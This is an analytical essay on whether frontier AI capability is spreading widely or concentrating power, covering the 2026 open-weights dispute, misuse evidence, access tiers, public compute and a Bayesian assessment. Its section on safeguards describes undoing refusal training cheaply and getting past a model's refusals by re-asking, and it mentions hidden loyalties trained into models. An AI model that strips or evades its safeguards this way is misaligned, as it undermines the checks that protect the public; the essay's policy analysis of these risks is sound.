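Governments can also use AI on the public. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department was using AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Three unions sued that October, arguing that the surveillance had frightened members out of speaking freely. The government could use AI this way because it had the accounts to search and the power to cancel visas.

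An older Dutch case involved much weaker technology but far more harm. The tax authority used a self-learning model to help decide which childcare benefit claims to investigate, and over several years officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Many had to repay money they didn't have. Journalists, lawyers and a few persistent members of parliament uncovered the scandal without comparable AI, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Institutions that check the state can evidently work without matching its technology, though in this case they took years.

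These cases are thin evidence and can't show which side gains more. People who win tell reporters, but nobody has counted the tenants who relied on a chatbot and lost their homes. Using AI hurt some people in court. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of court decisions about invented citations and similar errors, many from people without lawyers. Governments and companies also have strong reasons to keep their most effective uses secret. Most of the cases predate agents that can carry out days of work, so they may understate what both sides can do now.

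The AI companies could help fill the gap, since they can see which groups bring which problems to their models. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that only a handful of laboratories hold such data. It let three outside research groups design studies of Claude's users but collected the data itself. Logs like these would still end with the conversation, so they would not show how the landlord responds.

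A housing court could test whether access changes outcomes by offering free use of a good model to half of the tenants facing eviction, chosen by lottery, and then comparing how many in each half kept their homes. Researchers would also need to find out what the landlords were using. If the landlords' lawyers already had something better, the tenants might write much stronger defences and still win no more often than before.

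## Weighing wider access against misuse

When tenants can use a strong model to fight an eviction, fraudsters and hackers can usually get it too. Wider access can therefore make power less likely to concentrate and still leave people worse off, if enough of the new users do serious harm.

Misuse could also concentrate power. After an attack that shut down hospitals, a frightened public might accept mass surveillance, or a law that let only the government and two companies run powerful AI. Anyone who sees wide access as a good sign therefore needs some idea of how much harm comes with it.

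### The open-weights dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies signed Microsoft's letter of 24 July, which urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but signed that weekend. Anthropic didn't sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply the following Monday.

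The two sides agree on a lot. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

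Amodei and the signatories also agree that nobody can undo a release. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The two sides disagree about what to do. Amodei wants mandatory tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks, as well as alignment risks, where a model might pursue goals nobody intended. The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms, and they warn against premature restrictions.

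Waiting for proof of harm can work for a closed model, because the developer can withdraw it if harm is proven. With an open-weight model, it may be too late by then, so Amodei has the better argument on this point. But he accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and an American law wouldn't bind Moonshot.

Z.ai, which publishes open weights itself, also favours caution before a release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, concludes that open-weight developers should act on warning signs earlier than closed developers. This is a reason to wait when in doubt, unless the delay lets a small group entrench its power, which might be as hard to reverse as a release.

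The sharpest disagreement is over whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks, and that many teams will find and fix more flaws than a few can. They add that a handful of closed models would be single points of failure. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more. His main example is biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic-level virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

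A rough calculation shows why the answer may differ between software and biology. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and an attacker will find any that the defenders miss. If the defenders' model finds each flaw with a probability of 90%, the chance that at least one remains is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If a better model finds each flaw with 99% probability, the chance falls to about 18%. Strong AI could therefore favour defenders in the long run, provided they get it early and can install the repairs. The same reasoning is much less reassuring about biological viruses, because nobody can fix the human body's weaknesses overnight.

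### Who gains from each position

Most of the signatories would make money from wider use of open weights. Nvidia sells the chips, Microsoft and DigitalOcean rent out machines, and Meta and Mistral have published their own models. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his goal. According to Axios, David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business.

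These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't settle who is right. Google and OpenAI earn a lot from closed models and still signed the letter, although signing a letter requires little sacrifice.

Amodei's proposals could also limit how widely AI spreads, even without a ban. He wants tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He mainly fears a concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government uses AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people more deeply. But Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models. If the controls worked, newsrooms and small firms around the world would probably have weaker models to download, unless other developers released comparable ones.

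### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the best public experiment on biological misuse, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and chose 77 at random to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people assessing the samples didn't know who had used AI.

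Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did get further, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even hurt. The models often supplied incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

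So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is relevant to open weights because the models ran without safety classifiers, much as a downloaded model would. They included OpenAI's o3, and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 had reached o3's general level by January 2026. The result is therefore mildly reassuring about what beginners could do with the models available for download at that time. It is weak evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro, or about a trained biologist who would notice a wrong sequence. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

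### Polls about cyber incidents

The most direct evidence on how cyberattacks affect ordinary people comes from two polls by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out, and one in September. Falkman Olsson and Edelman compared the two in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing a cyber incident.

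A poll can miss a rise that affects millions of people. Epoch AI and Ipsos surveyed 2,015 adults in October. If the cyber polls were about that size and 10% of adults reported an incident in June, chance alone could move the result by about two percentage points. A real rise to 11%, which would mean more than two million extra victims, would probably go unnoticed.

Cyberattacks and scams were also already common, which makes any contribution from AI harder to see. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report*, which surveyed 4,682 American adults in March and April, found that about nine in ten had encountered a cyberattack or an attempted scam, and 17% had lost money to a scam.

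Given the polls, a sudden wave of attacks on households is unlikely. But the polls can't measure attacks on hospitals, companies or power grids, because householders may never hear about them. GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by about September, so the second poll came too early to show what people would do with it.

### Which safeguards survive the release of weights

The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, block some of them with classifiers, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI explains that these measures depend on controlling access, so nobody can apply them to every copy once the weights are public. A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, but users can often reverse this training easily. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

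Removing a model's refusals is also cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200. Other researchers removed the protections of a closed model too, through its developer's own service for adapting models. Unlike with an open model, though, the developer can detect this and cut the user off.

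Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to protect a model for longer than refusal training does. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the researcher Stephen Casper describes early evidence that this makes a model fairly resistant to later attempts to train it for harm. Such tools are still immature. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sets out 16 unsolved problems and notes that little research exists on safety tools for open weights.

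AISI's account shows which safeguards attackers can remove, but not how many people remove them or what they do afterwards. AISI tested only cyber abilities, and did so before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. A newer model might have better safeguards, or it might have worse ones and be more capable.

The size of frontier open-weight models gives some protection against misuse. Tse and colleagues expect misuse to come mostly from well-resourced actors, because the largest models are expensive to run and retrain. But a machine that can run K3 rents for about $38 an hour, which many criminal gangs could afford, so the cost may exclude more small organizations, such as village newspapers, than gangs.

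How much access is worth the risk depends largely on the capability. A union checking bills or a reporter reading contracts needs a model that is good with documents and the law, which are seldom the most dangerous skills. A developer could often withhold help with biological viruses without affecting most protective uses. The choice is harder for cyber skills, because a charity searching activists' phones for spyware needs some of the same knowledge as the people who installed it.

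### Strong AI for institutions that check power

If a capability is too dangerous to release to everyone, a developer still does not have to limit access to itself and one government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing strong capabilities with several institutions that can check one another, including different branches of government.

Giving a government auditor access to a frontier model could protect people who never use the model. Suppose a tax ministry uses AI agents to search for irregularities in the records of opposition politicians. The national auditor uses an equally good model to read the ministry's logs, which contain millions of entries. The auditor notices that the agents keep returning to the same forty people and tells a parliamentary committee, and a court orders the ministry to stop. A shopkeeper who might have been targeted next is safer, even if she has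 never heard of the auditor's model.

For this to work, the auditor needs more than the model. It needs the logs, staff who understand them and somebody with the authority to act. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that legislatures often lack both access and capacity, and that AI companies can't easily fill the gap because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Its proposals for the United States include:

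- a duty to log the government's use of AI and keep the logs as federal records
- automatic reports of suspicious AI behaviour to special courts or congressional committees
- the right for whistleblowers in national security to talk to Congress
- more capacity for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress
- training, technical staff and custom tools for lawmakers and judges

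The timing of access also matters. Forethought reports that an executive order gives some parts of the US government frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If those parts are all in the executive branch, that branch gets a head start over Congress, which is supposed to check it.

Sharing frontier AI among institutions does not spread the capability if one person or party controls them all. If the president's party runs the legislature and he appoints the auditor and the judges, giving each of them a frontier model only adds users on the president's side. Anyone assessing diffusion should count institutions as separate recipients only if they have recently ruled or voted against the people they are supposed to check, or if their members could do so without losing their jobs or budgets.

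Relying on one supplier causes a different problem. Suppose an auditor, a court and a newspaper each have a 30% chance of missing some abuse. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.

If all three use the same model and miss the abuse only when that model fails to flag it, the chance that all three miss it is still 30%. The model could fail because of an ordinary blind spot or because somebody trained a hidden loyalty into it. The supplier could also cut off all three at once, by choice or under a government order like the one in June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5.

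Using two suppliers helps, as does keeping an open-weight model in reserve. A parliament could run Kimi K3 on a rented machine, or on its own machine, which no hosting company could switch off. The model would be some months behind the ministry's, but it would keep working during a dispute with the supplier or the government.

Even if all this works, it protects people without giving them any leverage of their own. If the auditor decides a landlord's use of AI isn't worth investigating, the tenants need a model they can use themselves.

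### Access in tiers

Other proposals sort models or users into tiers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing how openly each model is released on a rigorous assessment of its risks. It finds that developers and governments have no common standard for when or how to release advanced models openly, so each developer can currently set its own limits to suit its business.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain decide instead who may use what. Their lowest tier is for learning, and people could use its models anonymously. The middle tier is for research and development, with identity checks that tighten as models become more capable. The top tier is for vetted organisations and purposes, with full records of use. A system's tier is the highest that any of four measures indicates:

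tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences of the field, intended use and safety).

Tiered access could protect people who never apply for it, because it would make it harder for a criminal to get a dangerous model anonymously. If a ministry also had to keep full records of its use of the model, and an independent body could read them, the rules would help expose official abuse.

But taking the maximum makes the scheme strict. Toh and Jain push a system towards the top tier if it can work for long periods with authority to act on a user's behalf, even if it is otherwise not very capable. Many ordinary AI agents do something like this. A tenants' union that wanted an agent to write to 300 contractors and chase up the replies might therefore need the same kind of vetting as an aviation company, without the lawyers a large firm has to fill in the forms.

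Toh and Jain recommend that independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers. A government that captured such an institute could still use it against a critical newspaper. The scheme could also strengthen a single supplier if only one company's models met the requirements for the top tier and every approved organisation had to buy from it.

Access tiers become less useful once someone elsewhere publishes an equally capable model, because criminals can download it while charities that obey the rules still wait for approval. A regulator should then have to show that a restriction still reduces harm before keeping it.

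### Publicly funded compute

Governments can also widen access by paying for hardware. Microsoft's letter asks policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets and tools for testing models. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes a "research commons", funded by public, philanthropic and company money, where scientists from many institutions could work with frontier-scale compute and the best models. He co-founded Databricks, which signed the letter, so he is not neutral either.

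One of his examples shows what researchers risk when they depend on a company. Anthropic had a policy that could quietly worsen some of its product's answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems, and it reversed the policy after criticism. Scientists with their own compute and an open-weight model could have kept working regardless of what Anthropic decided.

Konwinski accepts that even a well-funded commons wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on one. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic alone was spending about 400 times as much on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026. The government's money wouldn't train a rival to Anthropic's best model, but it would rent about 300 machines that can each hold Kimi K3. At 2,000 tokens a second per machine, they could serve roughly 30,000 heavy users.

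Public compute therefore looks more useful for running and studying existing models than for competing to build the next one. It could help people who never use it themselves, for example if university researchers used it to find a hidden loyalty in software the army was about to buy, or if legal-aid lawyers used it to prepare cases.

Public computing capacity has the same weak points as the other compromises. A ministry that allocates the machines can refuse researchers who study the ministry, and a parliament under its control can cut the budget. If an advisory board from large AI companies picks the projects, start-ups may get time only for work that doesn't threaten those companies. And if the government rents everything from one cloud provider, the provider can still raise the price or switch the machines off. Reserving part of the capacity for civil society, with places awarded by lottery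 among qualified applicants, would make favouritism harder.

### Telling a justified restriction from an entrenching one

A restriction on access can prevent harm and also help those who benefit from it stay in power. The details of the rule are better evidence of these effects than anyone's stated motives.

| | Signs that the restriction is justified | Signs that it entrenches its beneficiaries |
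|---|---|---|
| Scope | It blocks particular dangerous tasks, for officials and company staff as well as the public | It blocks the whole model, except for its authors and their partners |
| Duration | It ends on a set date unless someone proves it is still needed | It lasts until those who benefit agree to end it |
| Criteria | Anyone can read them, and a small organisation can meet them | They are secret, or depend on size or good relations |
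| Route of appeal | An independent body gives reasons by a deadline | The applicant can only ask the same people again |

*Scope* deserves the most attention, because a narrow restriction does limited damage even if it lasts too long. If a rule stops everyone outside a few secure laboratories from getting AI help with dangerous viruses, newsrooms and unions lose almost nothing. If a rule reserves all models above a certain test score for approved companies, they also lose those models' help with document analysis and legal work.

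The best *duration* for a restriction depends on the reason for it. If defenders need time to repair their software, the restriction can end when they have repaired it, or when attackers can download something just as good. A biological risk may last for many years, so a fixed end date could be reckless. Regular reviews are a reasonable substitute in that case, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the restriction.

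Some criteria for access have to stay partly secret, since an attacker could use a full description of what officials fear. But officials can publish who is eligible and what evidence applicants must provide, and show the secret part to a judge or a parliamentary committee.

The appeal has to be decided quickly enough to matter. If a newspaper loses access while covering an election, winning it back eighteen months later is too late. The body that hears the appeal also shouldn't depend on the developer or the ministry for its own access, because that would give it a reason to side with them.

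Suppose a government bars the public from using a new model for six months because it can hack into banks. The ministry that wrote the rule keeps using the model to search citizens' records, and anyone who objects can appeal only to the minister. The danger may be real and the six-month ban sensible, but exempting the ministry does nothing to protect the banks, so the government should have to justify the exemption separately.

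## Combining the measurements into one judgement

In December 2026 a reporter can subscribe to a very strong model on the day it comes out. But she can't use it to build the test attacks that an approved security firm can, and she doesn't know which models OpenAI's own staff are using. Whether mixed findings like these make power concentration look more or less likely depends on which kind of concentration the assessor worries about.

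### Two ways power could concentrate

The sole-winner hypothesis is that a single company or government pulls so far ahead that not even other powerful organisations can resist it. The ruling-group hypothesis is that a small set of companies and governments stays closely matched and together rules over everyone else.

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles Heuer wrote for CIA analysts, who often have to judge from incomplete information. His method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, starts by listing possible hypotheses, because an analyst who never thinks of the right one can't reach it. The analyst then writes the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, and marks which evidence helps most to tell the hypotheses apart.

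It is better to compare the hypotheses in a grid with three columns, one each for monopoly, rule by a small group, and healthy democracy. People who treat a short lag as good news often think of only two, monopoly and everything else, which puts rule by a small group in the same column as healthy democracy. The numbers here are invented, and each is the chance of seeing the observation if the hypothesis at the top of the column is true.

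| Observation | Sole winner | Ruling group | Power stays spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals match the leader within months | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Small organisations and individuals soon get the capability too, in a form they can use | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first number in the top row is low because a leader that is pulling away from everyone rarely has close rivals. The other two numbers in that row are nearly equal because closely matched rivals are common both where a few organisations rule and where nobody does.

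### Applying Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns numbers like these into a new estimate. Doctors can use it to work out how likely a patient is to have a disease after a positive test. For a hypothesis H and an observation E,

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)].

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance of a sole winner and, for the moment, considers only one alternative, that power stays spread out. She then learns that rivals have matched the leader within months. Her new estimate is

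0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.68 ≈ 6%.

If she does the same for a ruling group, again starting from 20%, she gets

0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.79 ≈ 19%.

The same short lag cuts the probability of a sole winner by more than two-thirds but hardly changes the probability of a ruling group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives a version of the rule that makes the reason easier to see. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a sole winner the ratio is 0.2/0.8, so the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:16 (one chance for, sixteen against). For a ruling group the ratio is 0.75/0.8, which is close to 1, so the odds barely change.

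A judge who takes both dangers seriously should use all three columns in one calculation. She might start with 20% for a sole winner, 20% for a ruling group and 60% for power staying spread out. She multiplies each percentage by the number in its column, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| What the judge knows | Sole winner | Ruling group | Power stays spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
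| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Rivals caught up within months | 6% | 22% | 72% |
| Rivals caught up, and so did small organisations and individuals | 3% | 13% | 83% |
| Rivals caught up, but small organisations and individuals did not | 9% | 32% | 59% |

The chance of a ruling group goes up slightly when the judge hears about the rivals, because a sole winner becomes less likely and the other two possibilities share the probability it lost. The increase doesn't mean that close rivalry favours a ruling group.

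In the bottom two rows, the lag among rivals is equally short. The chance of a ruling group falls to 13% if small organisations and individuals got the capability too, and rises to 32% if they didn't. In the bottom row, the two kinds of concentration have a combined chance of 41%, almost the same as the 40% the judge began with. If she had looked only at the rivals, she would have thought the combined chance had dropped to 28%.

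Multiplying the rows like this assumes that the observations are independent within each column. They aren't quite independent, because a rival that catches up may publish its weights, which helps small organisations catch up too. A more careful judge would estimate how often both catch up in each kind of world.

### What the result depends on

People start with different estimates of how likely power concentration is. With a starting estimate of 5% instead of 20%, the two-way calculation gives about 1% for a sole winner and just under 5% for a ruling group. With a starting estimate of 50%, it gives 20% and 48%. An optimist and a pessimist will therefore still disagree about how large the danger is, but they can agree that a short lag among rivals is good news because it divides the odds of a sole winner by four.

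The numbers in the grid matter more, because they determine which way the estimate moves. The chance of seeing a short lag if there will be a sole winner might be 0.5 rather than 0.2, because the leader could be hiding its best models or could pull away suddenly next year, once AI does most of the research. With 0.5, the estimate for a sole winner falls only from 20% to 14%.

For a ruling group, it is uncertain even whether a short lag should lower or raise the estimate. If rivals usually expose each other's abuses and compete for public support, a short lag would be much less common in a world heading for a ruling group. Giving it a probability of 0.4 in such a world lowers the estimate from 20% to 11%. But if rivalry mainly pushes organisations to replace their workers sooner, as at the port where six suppliers compete to sell AI, a short lag might be more common in such a world. A probability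 of 0.9 raises the estimate from 20% to 22%.

Whatever the starting estimate, a short lag among rivals raises the chance of a ruling group if such a lag is more than 0.8 likely where a ruling group forms, and lowers it if the figure is below 0.8, which is the chance of a short lag where power stays spread out. Nobody can tell 0.75 from 0.85 for an event that has never happened, so it seems fairest to say that a short lag leaves the chance of a ruling group roughly where it was, and to look for better evidence elsewhere.

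### Why a single score misleads

A judge might prefer to put everything into one index and watch whether it goes up or down. Competition authorities do something similar with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines as the sum of the squared market shares, in percentages. If one company holds all of some AI capability, the index is 100² = 10,000, its maximum. If five companies hold equal shares, it is

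5 × 20² = 2,000.

The index has fallen by 80%, but the public's share was zero before and is still zero.

American authorities generally treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so a market with five equal holders would still fall in that category. A sixth equal holder would lower the index to 1,667, which counts as moderately concentrated. The eight organisations in the narrow world, where capability spread only among the powerful, would score 1,250 if they had equal shares.

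The index can also rise when the public gains a larger share of a capability. Suppose one company holds half of it and a million households share the rest equally. The company contributes 50² = 2,500 and the households add almost nothing, so this world scores as more concentrated than the one where five companies hold everything. The index measures how a few large holders divide a market, which makes it useful for judging whether two of the five should merge, but it was not designed to measure whether households have any influence over those holders.

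A broader index has the same problem. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) warns that weights are value judgements whatever method produces them. Even equal weights are a choice. If a judge gives the eight groups of recipients equal weight, insiders, rival developers, governments and large firms together get half the total, and civil society gets an eighth.

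Giving more weight to better data can favour whatever is easiest to measure, according to the handbook. For AI, that is the gap between models on a leaderboard. Courts and unions have no lag figures, so they would drop out of the index.

An average can also hide a low score behind a high one. Suppose elite diffusion scores 90 out of 100 and broad diffusion scores 10. The average is 50, the same as if both had scored 50. Multiplying the scores and taking the square root gives 30, which penalises the imbalance but still lets high elite diffusion partly make up for low broad diffusion. According to the handbook, neither method suits someone who thinks a gain on one side cannot make up for a loss on the other. A judge worried about a ruling group should hold that view, so she should report the two scores side by side. The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would similarly assess each pair of groups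 separately.

If she has to publish one number anyway, the handbook recommends testing how much it changes with different weights, indicators and ways of combining them. Here, giving elite diffusion a quarter of the weight produces a score of 30 and giving it three-quarters produces 70, so a published score of 70 would mostly reflect her choice of weights.

### Reading the two kinds of diffusion together

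Keeping elite and broad diffusion apart leaves four combinations.

| | Broad diffusion is slow | Broad diffusion is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Elite diffusion is slow** | One leader is ahead of everybody. A sole winner becomes more likely, and this is the clearest warning of the four. | Everyone can use the leader's model but nobody can replace it. People benefit for as long as the leader lets them, and a sole winner is still a serious danger. |
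| **Elite diffusion is fast** | A few organisations have the capability and the public doesn't. A sole winner becomes less likely and a ruling group more likely, so the news may not be good overall. | Rivals and the public both have it. Both dangers shrink, as long as people can turn access into influence and misuse doesn't do too much damage. |

With GPT-4, OpenAI came close to combining slow elite diffusion and fast broad diffusion. For about a year after March 2023, anyone could subscribe to the model and no rival had clearly matched it. This combination can last only while the developer keeps the model's weights private, because rivals could download published weights.

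"Fast" has to be judged against how quickly a leader could do something that others can't reverse. Nobody knows how long that would take, and the time will probably shrink as AI speeds up. Six months is a reasonable cutoff for now. The judge should choose the cutoff before she looks at the data, or she may be tempted to adjust it to get the result she expected.

### An assessment for December 2026

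The entries below come from the earlier measurements. "Measured" includes survey results and published dates, and "judged" means someone had to weigh incomplete evidence.

| What to assess | State in early December 2026 | Basis | Fast or slow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Google took about six weeks to match Claude Fable 5.1 | Measured, but only one case | Fast |
| Downloadable models, general ability | 93 days behind, by Raschka's count | Measured | Fast |
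| Downloadable models, cyber ability | Six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI | Measured | Borderline |
| Subscribers | Access on release day, without some cyber and biology abilities | Measured | Fast for most work |
| Models on a household's own graphics card | Ten to fourteen months behind | Calculated from scores up to May | Slow |
| Restricted cyber abilities | Chosen partners since April, approved applicants since October, no date for anyone else | Measured | Slow |
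| Governments, courts and unions | No figures for how long they wait | Missing | Unknown |
| Unreleased models | Far stronger than public ones, according to Mills' sources | Judged | Insiders are ahead, by an unknown amount |
| Hardware | Five American companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025 | Measured | — |
| Use at work | 53% of US employees at least a few times a year, 16% daily | Measured | — |
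| Dependence on human workers | About 2% of US firms had cut jobs because of AI | Measured early in 2026 | — |
| Influence | A few tenants and patients have won disputes, while organisations with private data and legal powers probably gain more | Judged | — |

Elite diffusion is fast on this evidence. Broad diffusion is fast for jobs like reading contracts or preparing a court case, and slow for restricted cyber work or for anyone who needs a private model at home. December 2026 therefore falls between the two bottom cells of the four-way table, at a point that depends on the capability.

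A judge could start again from 20% for a sole winner, 20% for a ruling group and 60% for power staying spread out. Because the leading companies have much stronger models than the public lag suggests, she might raise the probability of a short lag if there is a sole winner from 0.2 to 0.4. She might also guess that the probability of a mixed record on broad diffusion is 0.5 under either kind of concentration and 0.6 if power stays spread out. Her estimates would then be about 10% for a sole winner, 19% for a ruling group and 71% for power staying spread out.

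The starting percentages are still invented, so these numbers aren't forecasts. The judgement is in the direction and rough size of the changes. Recent diffusion makes a sole winner perhaps half as likely as it seemed before, but barely changes the chance of a ruling group.

The estimate for a sole winner is shaky. If unreleased models are so far ahead that the public lag is no evidence for or against a sole winner, the chance should be 0.8, the same as if power stays spread out. The calculation then gives 18% for a sole winner, close to the original 20%. This entry could change the result more than any other in the table, and the evidence for it is a news report based on anonymous sources.

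The 2% figure for job cuts is encouraging, but it is better evidence of who has leverage today than of who will have it in 2030. Most people would also keep their jobs for a while in a world heading towards a ruling group.

### Common errors

Mistakes in judging diffusion often show in what somebody has counted.

- *Counting downloads as users.* The figure counts files or releases, not people. A hobbyist may download a model five times and never run it, while a hosting company may download it once and serve a million customers. Interconnects describes a "Cambrian Explosion" of open-weight models in 2025 but calls their adoption "brutally concentrated", so a long list of releases says little about use. Few households could run Kimi K3.1 Pro even if they downloaded it.
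- *Counting countries as citizens.* A map or a row of flags stands in for people. "China is three months behind" is really a statement about Moonshot, and it tells a factory worker in Chengdu nothing about what she can use. In June, Anthropic's new partners came from more than 15 countries, but there were only about 150 of them.
- *Treating public models as the frontier.* The lag starts on a release date. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years. A chart of public models that week would have left out the model that did it.
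- *Averaging across capabilities or tests.* One number covers several different abilities. CAISI's overall result for GLM-5.2, for example, understated its hacking ability by about two months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. The midpoint of seven months is wrong for both.
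- *Counting the same catch-up several times.* Several sources measure much the same thing, and the judge treats each as fresh evidence. If she applied the sole-winner ratio of one-quarter once for each of four published lags, her estimate would fall from 20% to 0.1%. The OECD's handbook warns about similar double counting when an index includes closely related indicators.

Averages also hide the point at which a model becomes good enough to do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, even though it was then more than half a year behind on Epoch AI's cyber index.

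### What would change the assessment

The most useful new evidence would be dates and test scores for unreleased models. If independent evaluators found that the best internal models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within weeks of each other, a sole winner would look much less likely. The chance of a ruling group wouldn't fall, since the public still wouldn't have those models. If one company's internal model were a year ahead of the others, the 10% estimate for a sole winner would be far too low.

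If the leading companies stopped public releases, both dangers would become more likely. Subscribers, who now get access immediately, would have to wait indefinitely. Smaller developers would also find it harder to catch up by distillation.

The supply of downloadable models depends heavily on China. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, newsrooms that need to run their own models would have to rely on companies like Amazon for new ones and would probably wait about twice as long.

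Only evidence about the people who get access last would ease the concern about a ruling group. One example would be a small model that ran on a household graphics card and was less than six months behind the frontier models on private tests. Another would be figures from Anthropic showing that small charities and foreign applicants get access to Mythos about as often, and as quickly, as large American companies.

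Evidence of influence should change the estimate most. If a lottery gave some tenants in a housing court free access to a good model, and they kept their homes noticeably more often than tenants who lost the lottery, that result should count for more than a further one-month reduction in the lag. But one court is a small sample, so the assessor should wait for a second result before changing her estimate by much.

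She should also watch how much employers still need people. If the share of firms cutting jobs because of AI rose from 2% to 20% in a year, she should raise her estimate of the chance of a ruling group, even if every lag in the table had halved.
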